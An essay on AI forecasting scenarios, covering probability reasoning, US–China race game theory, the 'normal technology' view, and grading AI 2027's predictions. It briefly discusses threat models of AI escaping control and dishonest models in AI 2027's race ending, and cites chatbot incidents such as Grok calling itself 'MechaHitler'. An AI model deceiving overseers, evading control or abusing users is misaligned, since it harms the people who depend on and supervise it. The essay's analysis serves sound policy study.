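GO-Science's main reason for not giving its scenarios probabilities is deep uncertainty, meaning that nobody knows the full range of possible outcomes, let alone their chances. It argues that more data and calculation cannot resolve this. A precise number could also mislead. Many officials would ignore Take-Off if they read that it had a 5 percent chance, even though a 5 percent chance of losing control of AI would deserve a great deal of attention. The number could soon be out of date too, since the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts by years within one year.

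*AI National Security Scenarios*, the report of a workshop run by the Canadian think tank Centre for International Governance Innovation, concluded that governments must prepare for the full range of AI futures, including superintelligence within five years.

The scenarios also overlap, and GO-Science expects the real future to combine parts of several, so their probabilities would not have to add up to 100 percent. Each scenario assumes that the British government introduces no new policies. GO-Science called it implausible that the government would do nothing before 2030, so none of the five is a forecast of what will happen.

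A planner with a limited budget has to assume some probabilities, even when the scenarios come without them. Suppose that a safeguard costs £100 million and would prevent £5 billion of damage, but only in Take-Off. It is worth buying if the chance of Take-Off is above 2 percent. A planner who weights all five scenarios equally assumes a 20 percent chance and would pay up to £1 billion. If the true chance were 1 percent, the safeguard would be worth only £50 million. Leaving out probabilities makes equal weights tempting, even though the futures are not presented as equally likely.

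The writers also judge likelihood without numbers when they discard a combination as implausible. GO-Science goes further in its general findings, where it expects a few companies to keep dominating the most advanced AI until 2030. That counts against its Open Frontier scenario, in which many companies and countries compete at the frontier, but the scenario's description does not include this caveat.

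Users add their own judgements. Britain's Department of Health and Social Care assumed that AI would be highly capable and used only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. That may be sensible for health policy, but in practice it gave the two slow futures no weight. If GO-Science had published estimates, other departments could check whether this choice agreed with the evidence.

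Evidence can reduce the uncertainty. For example, GO-Science raised the lowest level of capability in its set of scenarios because AI had advanced so much since 2023. Evidence that can change the range of plausible futures can also change how likely each part of that range is.

It would be better to assign probabilities to the uncertainties than to the stories. The probability of a whole story, with all its details, would be tiny and unhelpful. GO-Science's three paths for capability are much easier to estimate. In these paths, AI in 2030 outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks, matches most people at most tasks, or outperforms experts at virtually all tasks. Forecasters could estimate the chance of each path assuming that Britain introduces no new policies, just as the AI Futures Project's forecasts assume that governments do not slow companies down.

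A set of scenarios can include futures that experts consider unlikely. The experts whom Pavel and colleagues consulted in 2023 thought China was highly unlikely to make a major new breakthrough in AI, but RAND still published a scenario in which it did.

Experts could agree on some decisions even if their estimates varied widely. If they put the chance of superhuman AI escaping control at anywhere from 1 to 30 percent, they would disagree about the £100 million safeguard, which is worth its cost only if the chance is above 2 percent. They would all support a safeguard that prevented the same damage for £10 million, because it is worth its cost if the chance is above 0.2 percent.

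## Judging whether a scenario is plausible

A planner can prepare for several futures without estimating how likely each one is, but anyone who relies on a single story, such as *AI 2027*, has to decide how much to believe it, usually years before it can be checked against events. The critique by titotal dealt with the model behind the story's date. A reader can also test the story itself by estimating how likely it is that all its steps happen, allowing for the way detail makes a story more persuasive, asking whether each government would act as described, and comparing it with a rival account of the same technology.

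### Multiplying the steps

Ten details that are each 80 percent likely have an 11 percent chance of all being true if they are independent, but the steps of a good story usually depend on each other. In *AI 2027*, for example, American cyberattacks on DeepCent become likely because China has just stolen a model.

A sequence of steps can be much more likely when the steps are linked than when they are independent. Suppose each of ten steps has an 80 percent chance overall, but each step after the first has a 95 percent chance if the previous step happened and a 20 percent chance if it didn't. The chance of the whole sequence is then 0.8 × 0.95⁹, or about 50 percent. Links can also make the sequence less likely, for example if an early theft makes a company tighten its security and so prevents a later one. Depending on the links, the chance that all ten steps happen can be anywhere from 0 to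 80 percent.

If the probability given to each step in a scenario already assumes that the earlier steps happened, the probability of the whole scenario is the product of those figures, however closely the steps are linked. *AI 2027* was written in chronological order, so each step was a judgement about what would happen next given everything that had happened so far. If ten such steps are each judged 80 percent likely, the whole sequence is about 11 percent likely. Raising that figure because the steps are linked would count the links twice.

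The conclusion of a story can be much more likely than the whole story. Suppose a story has ten independent steps, each 80 percent likely, and its conclusion needs only three of them. Those three have a 51 percent chance of all happening, and the other seven could go differently without changing the ending. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the month of the theft, the committee's vote count and the choice of weapon in 2030 could all be wrong, and people could still lose control. But if OpenBrain's models turned out to be honest, the ending would no longer follow.

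According to AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, a scenario written as a story doesn't make clear which details its conclusion depends on, so debates about it can get stuck on minor points. It also doesn't show how confident its writers are, because it would be awkward to write that something happens "with 38% probability" and then continue the plot. To criticize a scenario usefully, a reader can remove one step and check whether the ending still follows.

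### The most likely year and the median

The title of *AI 2027* refers to Kokotajlo's most likely year, not to his median, which was later. An invented forecast shows how far apart the two can be:

| Year | Chance that the event happens then | Chance that it has happened by the end |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 8% | 8% |
| 2027 | 20% | 28% |
| 2028 | 15% | 43% |
| 2029 | 10% | 53% |
| 2030 | 7% | 60% |
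| 2031–2035 | 15% | 75% |
| Later or never | 25% | – |

This forecaster's most likely year is 2027, but they give a 72 percent chance that the event comes later or never, and their median is 2029. Either year is an honest summary, but a title with the most likely year sounds much more confident than one with the median. Scott Alexander's "80th percentile" label avoids this problem because readers can see from it that about 80 percent of futures are slower.

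New evidence can change the median without changing the most likely year. If the forecaster shifts five percentage points each from 2028 and 2029 to "later or never", the median moves to the end of 2030, but 2027 remains the most likely year. *AI 2027* could therefore keep its title without contradiction when Kokotajlo's median moved later. A forecaster can also keep naming the same year while becoming less confident in it.

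Writing a story one step at a time can also make it too fast. Suppose a plot has three steps, each with a 50 percent chance of taking one year, a 30 percent chance of taking two, and a 20 percent chance of taking five. A writer who gives every step its most likely length finishes the plot in three years. But there is only a 12.5 percent chance that all three steps go that quickly, and the median for the whole plot is six years. Research projects and negotiations are often similar, since they can run late by much more than they can finish early.

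### How detail persuades

Few people multiply probabilities while reading a story, and experiments suggest that added detail often makes an event seem more likely. In 1982 the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman asked 245 Canadian undergraduates and 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul to estimate the chances of various events in 1983. Most of those at the congress were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. For each event, one group saw the outcome alone and another saw it together with a possible cause. These are the average (geometric mean) estimates:

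| Outcome | Added cause | Outcome alone | Outcome with cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flood in North America drowns more than 1,000 people (students) | An earthquake in California | 2.2% | 3.1% |
| American oil consumption falls by 30 percent (forecasters) | A dramatic rise in oil prices | 0.22% | 0.36% |
| The United States and the Soviet Union suspend diplomatic relations (forecasters) | A Russian invasion of Poland | 0.14% | 0.47% |

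The forecasters who read about both an invasion and a break in relations gave an estimate more than three times as high as those who read only about the break. But the combination can't be more likely, because every future with both events is also a future with a break in relations. Psychologists call this error the conjunction fallacy. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people first judge how likely the outcome would be if the cause occurred, and that this higher figure raises their estimate of both happening.

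A more charitable explanation is that the mention of Poland may have reminded one group of a real danger that the other had overlooked, since no forecaster saw both versions. In that case, the main mistake would be overlooking the danger, and a scenario that drew attention to it would be serving its purpose.

That explanation works less well when people see both descriptions at once. Tversky and Kahneman asked 115 students whether a man chosen at random from a health survey was more likely to have had a heart attack, or to have had a heart attack and be over 55. Fifty-eight percent chose the second. When the question instead involved two unrelated men, one who had had a heart attack and another who was over 55, 29 percent of a separate group of 90 students made the same error. The apparent link between age and heart attacks had made the longer statement more convincing.

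Adding a motive has a similar effect. In another experiment, students read about a businessman under police investigation and ranked possible findings by likelihood. When one finding was that he had killed an employee, 23 percent thought it more likely than that he was a drug addict. When the finding was that he had killed the employee to stop him talking to the police, 50 percent did. The researchers found that a motive has the most effect when it explains the act, seems fairly likely and would not have come to mind unprompted. In *AI 2027*, China delays its theft because it expects only one chance, which is a motive of this kind. It makes the theft easier to believe, though a theft for that particular reason must be less likely than a theft for any reason.

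Imagining an event can make it seem more likely, even without an explanation of what would cause it. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) asked 97 students before the 1976 American election to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined a Carter victory thought it more likely than those who imagined a Ford victory did. A second experiment asked 93 students to imagine a good or a bad season for a college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major end-of-season game, but they did not predict more wins. In both experiments, students who also had to explain the imagined event made much the same predictions as those who only imagined it.

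A few minutes of imagining affected those students, while the *AI 2027* team spent over a year on its story. The AI Futures Project acknowledges the danger and gives it as one reason to write many scenarios with different starting points.

Considering more scenarios can lead forecasters to give some of them too much probability. The psychologist Philip Tetlock had experts work through scenarios to help them keep other possibilities in mind. According to Econlib's summary (2006), the exercise led them to raise their probabilities for events that then didn't happen. The most prone to this were specialists in the topic who were "foxes", Tetlock's name for people who draw on many ideas. "Hedgehogs", who see the world through one big idea, avoided the error because they dismissed the odd possibilities. But dismissing an odd event only helps when it doesn't happen, and an event that didn't happen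 may still have deserved a higher probability.

Forecasters can guard against this by checking that the probabilities of mutually exclusive futures add up to no more than 100 percent. A forecaster who raises one after reading a vivid story then has to lower another. *Burdensome Details*, an essay about the Istanbul experiment, recommends noticing every "and" in a prediction and cutting the probability sharply for each. The forecasters given the Poland scenario would have had to divide their estimate by more than 3.4 to bring it below the other group's.

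Plans are especially easy to overrate. Tversky and Kahneman point out that stories bias people toward outcomes reached by a series of likely steps and against outcomes that can come about in many unlikely ways. A treaty that needs ten independent things to go right, each with a 90 percent chance, has a 35 percent chance of working. Failure is almost twice as likely, but no single way of failing looks probable enough to write about. Tversky and Kahneman still consider scenarios useful for stimulating the imagination and establishing that an outcome is feasible, but they object to using scenarios as the main way to set a probability.

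### Asking whether the world is in equilibrium

Every step in a scenario can be likely, and the scenario can still depend on someone missing an obvious opportunity. The AI Futures Project therefore asks of every scenario, "Is the world in equilibrium?" This means that every actor has already done what best serves its interests, given what the others have done and the limits it faces. For example, a treaty between two countries that would otherwise be racing has to hold even when both try to get out of it. Tabletop exercises help with this test because each player looks after one actor's interests.

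*AI 2027* passes the test at some points, such as China's decision to wait before stealing a model. It is harder to explain why China never attacks Taiwan, which makes most of America's AI chips, when both governments think that a small lead is decisive and that China is losing. Real countries miss opportunities through ignorance or poor coordination, but the AI Futures Project's rule is that a writer who has a country miss one should explain why.

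One reader objected that the test makes no sense for leaders like President Trump, whose tariffs and incoherent export controls the reader attributed to ego or whim. The reader argued that if Xi Jinping insulted Trump over AI on national television, American policy would change enormously even though neither country's incentives would change much.

This is a strong objection to any story in which "the United States" calculates like one person. A writer can partly meet it by describing the interests of the leader, which may include pride or re-election, instead of those of the nation. But the writer has to settle the leader's motives before working out the plot, because inventing a new motive for every decision can make any plot seem plausible. If a leader really is unpredictable, the forecast should be less certain, which isn't possible with a single story.

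### A race with two countries

Game theory expresses the equilibrium test mathematically. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a RAND study, reduces the race to a single decision in which two identical countries choose at the same time between a cautious pace and a faster one that neglects safety. In the model, one country is certain to develop AGI, and the other gets a smaller reward from using it later. If either country races, both suffer the same harm.

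Suppose that developing AGI first is worth 10 and coming second is worth 2. Countries moving at the same pace have equal chances, but a cautious country facing a racing one has only a 25 percent chance of being first. If America races alone and the harm is 1, it can expect 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 2 − 1 = 7. These are its expected results for two sizes of harm, and China's are the mirror image:

| America's choice | Harm of 1, China cautious | Harm of 1, China races | Harm of 3, China cautious | Harm of 3, China races |
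|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 6 | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| Race | 7 | 5 | 5 | 3 |

When the harm is 1, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. America does better by racing, whatever China does, and the same is true for China. Both therefore race and get 5 each, though each would have got 6 if both had been cautious.

When the harm is 3, America prefers caution as long as China is cautious, and neither country has a reason to start racing. But if China races, America still does better by racing. Mutual caution and mutual racing can therefore both last, depending on what each country expects the other to do. Game theorists call this a coordination game. Cooperation becomes possible when the harm exceeds the advantage of racing alone, which here is (0.5 − 0.25) × (10 − 2) = 2, while a smaller harm produces the dilemma.

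Even when mutual restraint is possible, it may be hard to achieve. With an advantage of 2 and a harm of 3, America should hold back only if it thinks the chance that China will too is more than two-thirds (2 divided by 3). If the harm were 20, a chance above 10 percent would be enough. Abraham and colleagues therefore conclude that the countries would need ways to verify each other's behaviour as well as a shared view of the danger.

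The conclusion that a country should always race when its rival does rests on a doubtful assumption. In the RAND model, one racing country causes the full harm even if its cautious rival develops AGI first, so a second racer adds no danger. If the harm instead occurred only when a country that raced got there first, America could do better by staying cautious while China raced. With a harm of 10, its expected payoff could be −3.5, compared with −4 if it raced too. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that two racers might be more dangerous than one, and that this would change the strategies.

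### When the race lasts several rounds

Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives. In the meantime, each country gains something from ordinary progress in AI. The countries can agree to be cautious and threaten to race from then on if either breaks the agreement.

That threat weakens as AGI seems nearer. Suppose the harm is 1, which gives both countries a reason to race in a single round. Suppose also that ordinary progress earns each country 1 per round while both are cautious and 0.5 while both race, and that a country that breaks the agreement earns 2 in that round. If the chance of AGI in each round is 10 percent, keeping the agreement is worth 15 and breaking it about 11. If the chance is 50 percent, keeping it is worth 7 and breaking it 7.25, so the agreement fails.

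This fits Intelligence Rising, where some games had an early pause but no team waited once it could deploy transformative AI. In *AI 2027*, diplomats first consider a treaty in August 2027, when AI research is already running at 25 times its normal speed. By this reasoning, an agreement would have been easier a few years earlier, though few officials would have seen the need for one then.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a later RAND study, is more pessimistic about cooperation. It also begins with a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Cooperation would produce the most economic growth, but each country's best strategy is to sabotage the other. Root then adds repeated rounds, pre-emptive strikes, and "wonder weapons" that might come from AGI, each of which worsens the rivalry. Conditions for cooperation appear only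 when the model also includes dangers that build up for both sides, such as misuse or misaligned AI.

Repetition can sustain cooperation in one of the two studies but adds to instability in the other. In both, shared danger makes restraint attractive. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, go further and conclude that mutual restraint is already the rational choice for each country. In the table above, that holds if the harm is 3 and each country trusts the other, but not if the harm is 1. Most of the argument is therefore about how large the danger and the prize are, which game theory can't determine.

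Leaders act on what they believe they would gain by reaching AGI first, so the true gain does not necessarily decide what happens. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers published by RAND, the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI would not let a country safely disarm a nuclear rival, because nobody could test such an attack realistically and the defender could use decoys and other ways to deliver its weapons. If Fearon is right, being first is worth less than the governments in *AI 2027* suppose. But another contributor, Karl Mueller, points out that a country could still attack because it wrongly feared that its rival was about to gain this power. The behaviour of officials in *AI 2027* can therefore be plausible even if they are wrong to believe in a decisive lead.

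The contributors disagree about whether speed makes such mistakes more likely. Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period when neither side knows what the other can do, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage replies that racing makes companies and governments cut corners on safety and security. An open race would also be hard to arrange. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe note that civilian and military AI are often identical, so inspectors would need access to both economic and military secrets. They propose that leading countries and companies form a cartel that makes military AI easy to distinguish from civilian AI.

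Countries that can't verify much have alternatives to sabotage. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr recommends combining restraint, assurances and resilience instead of threatening preventive war. *AI 2027* has its governments consider strikes, sabotage and treaties but gives little attention to making each country less afraid of coming second, so a scenario that tests Mazarr's approach would be more useful than another invasion plot.

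### AI as a normal technology

The best-known rival to *AI 2027* is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. The Knight First Amendment Institute published it in April 2025, the same month *AI 2027* appeared. The essay compares AI to electricity and the internet, which both changed the world, but people controlled them and adopted them slowly. It rejects treating AI as a separate species that may become superintelligent.

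The essay distinguishes between inventing a method, building products with it, and changing how people work. Each stage has its own delays. In fields where mistakes can kill people, adoption may come decades after invention, and for good reasons. One of the essay's examples is a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool was accurate in its developer's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

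The case for gradual change is strongest when its proponents grant that AI will become extremely capable. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and call AI transformative, but argue that people and organisations will set the pace of change. For instance, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years. If discovery takes four of the ten years needed to develop a drug, even instant discovery would leave six years of work, making development only about 1.7 times as fast.

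New models alone can't prove or refute this argument, whether they improve or disappoint. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) warned that readers drawn towards their view by the disappointing GPT-5 might have misunderstood that view. They also stressed that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable.

Kapoor and colleagues do not regard delays as fixed either. They criticise both people who treat today's professions and rules as permanent and people who expect superintelligence to remove every obstacle. For drugs, they ask whether computer simulations could replace some testing and whether regulators could work differently. This makes their position more realistic but harder to turn into dates, because the length of each delay depends partly on how hard people try to shorten it.

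The AI Futures Project argues that earlier technologies are a poor guide to AI's effect on jobs. When machines took over one kind of work in the past, people moved to another, and retraining programmes helped because there were still jobs that machines couldn't do. The group asks where people would go if an AI could do all knowledge work, and how long automated researchers would take to solve robotics and automate manual work as well.

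*AI 2027* also avoids many of the usual delays in adopting new technology. Between March and December 2027, the crucial changes happen inside OpenBrain, whose engineers can use a new model without waiting for regulators to approve it or hospitals to trust it. Slow adoption elsewhere is a weak objection to this part of the scenario, because superintelligence could arrive while most of the economy still runs on older software.

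The objection is much stronger against the events that follow. Within weeks, officials across Washington depend on Agent-5's advice, and by the end of 2028 special economic zones are producing a million robots a month. In AI 2027, this happens because both governments fear losing the race and so remove the obstacles. That is a reasonable use of the equilibrium test, but it requires every agency, supplier and local government involved to act on the same fear at the same speed.

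The two accounts conflict most directly over research inside AI companies. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between tasks whose answers a computer can check, where AI has improved rapidly, and open-ended work. In their trial, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected research papers written by AI agents. METR's evidence that AI has sped up progress at Anthropic does not contradict this result, since people there still choose what to research. If open-ended research remains difficult for AI, the fast takeoff in *AI 2027* won't happen, however quickly hospitals or regulators adapt. If AI masters it, Kapoor and colleagues' argument about slow institutions still holds, but those institutions would no longer protect anyone from what happens inside the company.

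In a joint article, *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor, 2025), members of the two camps agreed that AI will matter to the economy at least as much as the internet has, and that it may keep failing at some routine tasks through 2029. In November 2026, the forecasters expected that AI could replace a company's researchers in 2027. If that happens, such failures are less likely to last through 2029, though an AI could be excellent at research and still unreliable at other things.

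They also agree that nobody has solved alignment, so training a model well is not enough to make it safe. Both want to keep AI from controlling critical systems on its own, and both support transparency from developers, independent audits, and governments that can follow what companies are doing. They welcome the spread of useful AI through the economy. Most importantly, although they disagree about whether AI will soon improve itself, they both want to prevent a company from letting that happen unmonitored.

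## Checking scenarios against events

Events eventually settle some arguments about whether a scenario is plausible. By December 2026, readers could compare 20 months of *AI 2027* with what had happened, and its authors and several outsiders had graded it. Their scores differ, often because they used different grading rules rather than because they disagreed about the facts.

### Turning a story into a test

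A grader starts by listing the scenario's dated claims and deciding what would count as each one coming true. Some claims are numerical, such as a company's revenue in a given month, and others are descriptive, such as AI agents that look impressive in demonstrations but prove unreliable at work. It helps to score the two kinds separately, because it is easy to measure how close a number was.

To score a scenario numerically, the grader can calculate its pace, which is the time the scenario takes to reach a given level divided by the time reality takes. A pace of 50 percent means that reality takes twice as long. In *AI 2027*, for example, the leading company is worth $500 billion in June 2025, two or three months after the scenario came out. OpenAI reached that value in October. The pace is about 30 to 50 percent, depending on the exact days used in June and October. The AI Futures Project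 scored it at 44 percent.

Vague dates make a scenario harder to check. In July 2025, *Agents lag behind AI 2027's schedule* (wingspan, 2025) argued that AI agents were behind the scenario's "mid 2025" section. Lifland mostly agreed, but explained that the team had meant the end of August and had never made that clear. That autumn, *Checking in on AI-2027* found that every prediction for August had essentially come true by the end of September, and described progress as about a month behind. Because the predictions covered only five months, a one-month delay means that progress ran at about 83 percent of the predicted pace.

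Descriptive predictions also need rules for what counts as a counterexample. *AI 2027* predicted that 2025 would bring no more incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, such as a Google chatbot telling a user to die. Then Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began calling itself "MechaHitler". A note in the scenario had excluded anything that users deliberately provoked, but Grok's behaviour was partly provoked and partly spontaneous. The authors treated the incident as a potential counterexample.

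### The authors' grading in February 2026

The authors' main result, in AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), was that the numbers were moving at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, while most of the descriptions were on schedule. These are the main measurements:

| Measure | *AI 2027* | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% | Far behind |
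| Time horizon for coding at 80% success | Two different curves | Steady growth | 104% or 66% of the pace |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion | Slightly ahead |
| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 | 44% of the pace |
| Compute | Rapid growth | Rapid growth | Mostly on pace |
| AI's contribution to software research | Already useful in early 2025 | Smaller than the authors had thought | Far behind |

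The SWE-bench result was the most surprising. Scores started at 72 percent and rose by only 2.5 points, instead of the predicted 13. Respondents to a survey about AI in 2025 also overestimated progress on this test. They predicted 88 percent by the end of the year, and the best model reached 81 percent.

The time horizon comparison has two results because the team had published two predictions. Measured time horizons kept up with a typical curve from the April 2025 model, among those that produce a superhuman coder in March 2027. They fell a third behind the curve on the faulty graph that the team had shared as the scenario's prediction. The dispute is over which curve counts as the forecast, and nobody disputes METR's measurements.

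The size of the largest training run may be an exception for compute. The authors' best guess was that no company had trained anything much larger than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. They were very unsure, because companies keep these figures secret.

The overall figure also depends on the averaging method. The 65 percent is an average across categories, such as revenue or compute. Averaging the 15 individual predictions instead gives 75 percent, and their median is 84 percent. Seven of the 15 are about compute, which was mostly on pace.

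For example, suppose the seven compute predictions all run at 100 percent of the predicted pace, and four other categories each contain two predictions running at 50 percent. The average across predictions is then 73 percent, but the average across categories is only 60 percent. The authors preferred to average across categories because they care more about how capable AI becomes than about how many chips go into it. That is a sensible reason, though someone who thinks compute drives everything else could fairly choose the higher figure.

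The team behind AI 2027 thought its description of agents had been right. The scenario described advertisements in which an AI orders a burrito, and OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT agent showed the agent booking a trip. As predicted, few people used such assistants at first, while coding agents spread quickly. Claude Code was earning more than $500 million a year by September 2025.

AI 2027 was most clearly wrong about competition among American AI companies. Its fictional leading company, OpenBrain, is three to nine months ahead of its American rivals, but the authors estimated the real lead at zero to two months. One reader objected that no company could be called the leader, since each was ahead in something different.

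### Moving the dates

Dividing the time a scenario allows for an event by the relative pace of actual progress gives a new date for that event. Agent-2 triples the speed of OpenBrain's algorithmic research in January 2027, 21 months after April 2025. At 65 percent of the scenario's pace, this would take 21 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 32 months, which moves the event to December 2027. In the race ending, superintelligence arrives after 32 months, and the same calculation moves it from December 2027 to May 2029.

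| Pace | Events of January 2027 | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 58% (lowest category average) | April 2028 | November 2029 |
| 65% (headline figure) | December 2027 | May 2029 |
| 75% (average prediction) | August 2027 | November 2028 |
| 84% (median prediction) | May 2027 | June 2028 |

The choice of average alone moves the projected date of Agent-2 by almost a year. The AI Futures Project also ran its newer model with slower growth in compute and staff, which moved the projected takeoff from between late 2027 and mid-2029 to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

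Stretching the whole story assumes that events keep moving at 65 percent of its pace. In the ten months to February 2026, they covered 6.5 months of the story, leaving another 14.5 months before January 2027. If events had then sped up to match the story, the ones it places in January 2027 would happen around the end of April 2027, not in December. A pace measured over ten months can't rule out such a speedup, especially when the story is about AI speeding up its own development.

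### The argument over AI's contribution to research

The blog Second Thoughts objected that the 65 percent figure mostly reflected benchmarks and data centres. It argued that the most important part of the forecast was how much AI speeds up AI research, where the authors had scored themselves at only 17 percent.

Kokotajlo replied in the comments that this score was harsh. When the team wrote *AI 2027*, METR had not yet published its trial in which programmers took longer with early-2025 AI tools than without them. The team later lowered its estimate of how much AI had been helping when the story began. By the end of 2025, it thought AI was helping about as much as it had originally estimated for April.

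Suppose the team had predicted that the research speedup from AI would rise from 1.2 to 1.4 times, and later concluded that it had really risen from 1.0 to 1.2. The speedup would have grown as fast as predicted, but a grader who used the original starting point of 1.2 would find no growth. Kokotajlo was right that a low score didn't mean slow growth, and Second Thoughts was still right that AI was helping less than the story said.

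In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues graded the scenario again and estimated that events were moving at 70 to 90 percent of its pace. Part of the increase was real, since revenue had overtaken the forecast and private trades in the spring had valued the leading companies at around $1 trillion, matching the scenario's figure for April. But the team had also dropped its oldest predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmarks. SWE-bench had been one of the slowest measures, so removing it probably raised the estimate.

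The largest error in August concerned a survey measure of how important the public considers AI, which had not risen. The forecasters felt that people were talking about AI far more than a year earlier and wondered whether they had picked a poor measure. A reader replied that the forecasters were judging by people who follow AI, and that most of the public had ignored or dismissed a recent incident involving Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. A member of the team conceded that, without other evidence, readers should trust the survey over the team's impressions.

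That exchange also raised the point that public concern is a fair test of the whole scenario but a poor test of its speed, because concern does not make models improve faster. Leaving it out would have raised the measured pace and made the projected dates earlier.

Lifland and colleagues calculated that Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027 at 75 percent of the scenario's pace, or in early 2028 at 60 percent. Kokotajlo treated this as a further check on his forecast and moved the forecast one month earlier.

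### The end of 2026, in the story and in reality

By late 2026, AI progress was ahead of the scenario on some measures. In November, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up overall progress as much as it does in the scenario five months later. In August, even the most aggressive version of their own model, Kokotajlo's, had given this a chance of less than 4 percent.

The lead looks smaller when calculated from the scenario's own figures. Algorithms account for about half of AI progress in the story, so if AI makes algorithmic research *m* times as fast, overall progress runs at (1 + *m*) ÷ 2 times its normal speed. The estimate of 1.7 for Anthropic implies an *m* of 2.4. In *AI 2027*, *m* is 1.9 at the end of 2026 and 3 in January 2027, so reality would be only a month or two ahead of the scenario.

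The uncertainty is larger than either lead. The figure of 1.7 comes from attributing 80 percent of a doubling to AI (2^0.8 ≈ 1.7). METR would not have been surprised by a total speed-up of 1.3 to 3 times, and the same calculation gives values of *m* from about 1.5 to 3.8. The scenario reaches those values in early 2026 and March 2027, so Anthropic could be most of a year behind it or several months ahead.

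Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold that is met when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. The company told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had already met it.

Revenue is easier to compare. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reports that Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year in September 2026. *AI 2027* has the leading company earning $38 billion a year that month, and the authors expected at most $55 billion for 2026 when they listed what to watch. Todd also found no large effect on employment or economic growth by October, which is compatible with *AI 2027*, where AI has taken some jobs by late 2026 and created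 others.

In April 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown security flaws, an ability the story doesn't give to Agent-2 until early 2027. Security at AI companies, however, lagged behind the story, which has OpenBrain protected against criminal gangs and disgruntled employees by mid-2026. Lifland and colleagues thought that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI deserved that rating, because neither was secure against its own AI agents, though the companies might do better if judged only on how well they protected model weights.

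| Claim in *AI 2027* | Situation in late 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| AI speeds up algorithmic research 1.9 times by the end of 2026 | About 2.4 times at Anthropic, with a wide range | On time or early |
| Leading company earns $38 billion a year in September 2026 | $65 billion | Early |
| AI's hacking ability alarms officials in early 2027 | It did so in 2026 | Early |
| Washington becomes deeply involved in 2027 | It restricted releases in June 2026 but not internal use | Early, but different |
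| OpenBrain leads its US rivals by 3–9 months | Several companies compete for the lead | Different |
| China begins merging its AI companies in mid-2026 | They still compete | Late, or wrong |
| OpenBrain can resist criminal gangs by mid-2026 | Leading companies fall short | Late |
| AI takes some jobs and creates others | No large effect on total employment | Roughly right |

Some claims about late 2026 had not come due when the team regraded the scenario in August, and they show why graders need rules in advance. AI Futures Project wrote that the stock market rises 30 percent in 2026 but did not name an index. The scenario also describes a 10,000-person protest against AI in Washington, but organisers and police may give different counts. In another claim, the Pentagon "quietly" expands its contracts with OpenBrain, so a grader who finds no evidence can't tell whether the prediction failed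 or the expansion was kept secret.

### Counting 53 predictions

About a year after *AI 2027* appeared, an independent tracker with no connection to its authors gave these results for 53 of its predictions:

| Status | Predictions |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | 14 |
| Ahead | 3 |
| On track | 10 |
| Behind | 4 |
| Emerging | 13 |
| Not yet testable | 9 |

Of the predictions, 26 percent were confirmed. Adding those that were ahead or on track gives 51 percent, the figure the tracker presents. Leaving out predictions that were still emerging or not yet testable, 27 of the remaining 31, or 87 percent, were confirmed, ahead or on track. All three figures are correct, but a reader who sees only one learns little about how the predictions fared.

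The tracker's author noticed that predictions about security and government were coming true earlier than those about benchmarks. This may be partly because the story's early benchmark claims were unusually ambitious. The pattern still matters for anyone who planned to wait until the capabilities arrived before preparing for the risks.

AI agents gather evidence for the tracker every week, and a person approves each change of status. The tracker also lists what would change each verdict, so a critic can object to those criteria before knowing the result.

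### "What 2026 Looks Like", five years later

Kokotajlo's reputation rests largely on his 2021 essay. When he went through it with the editor Clara Collier, he judged it less generously than Astral Codex Ten had (Collier 2026, *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*).

Kokotajlo foresaw training runs that cost over $100 million, with enough revenue by 2023 to pay for them. He also predicted that models would write "notes to self" before answering, and that developers would then arrange several AIs into "bureaucracies" that check one another's work. Both are now standard, as are AI assistants, which he had expected in 2026. He said he had reasoned from what the technology could obviously do next, and that he "kind of got lucky" with the exact years.

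Kokotajlo got some of these predictions right for the wrong reasons. He thought companies would create agents by training language models on games, such as Diplomacy, but they used mathematics, coding and web research. He had not considered how expensive it is for a model to process video games, or how little a company would earn from an assistant that plays them. A grader who checks only whether agents arrived in 2025 would miss these errors, which matter if one wants to extend the forecast.

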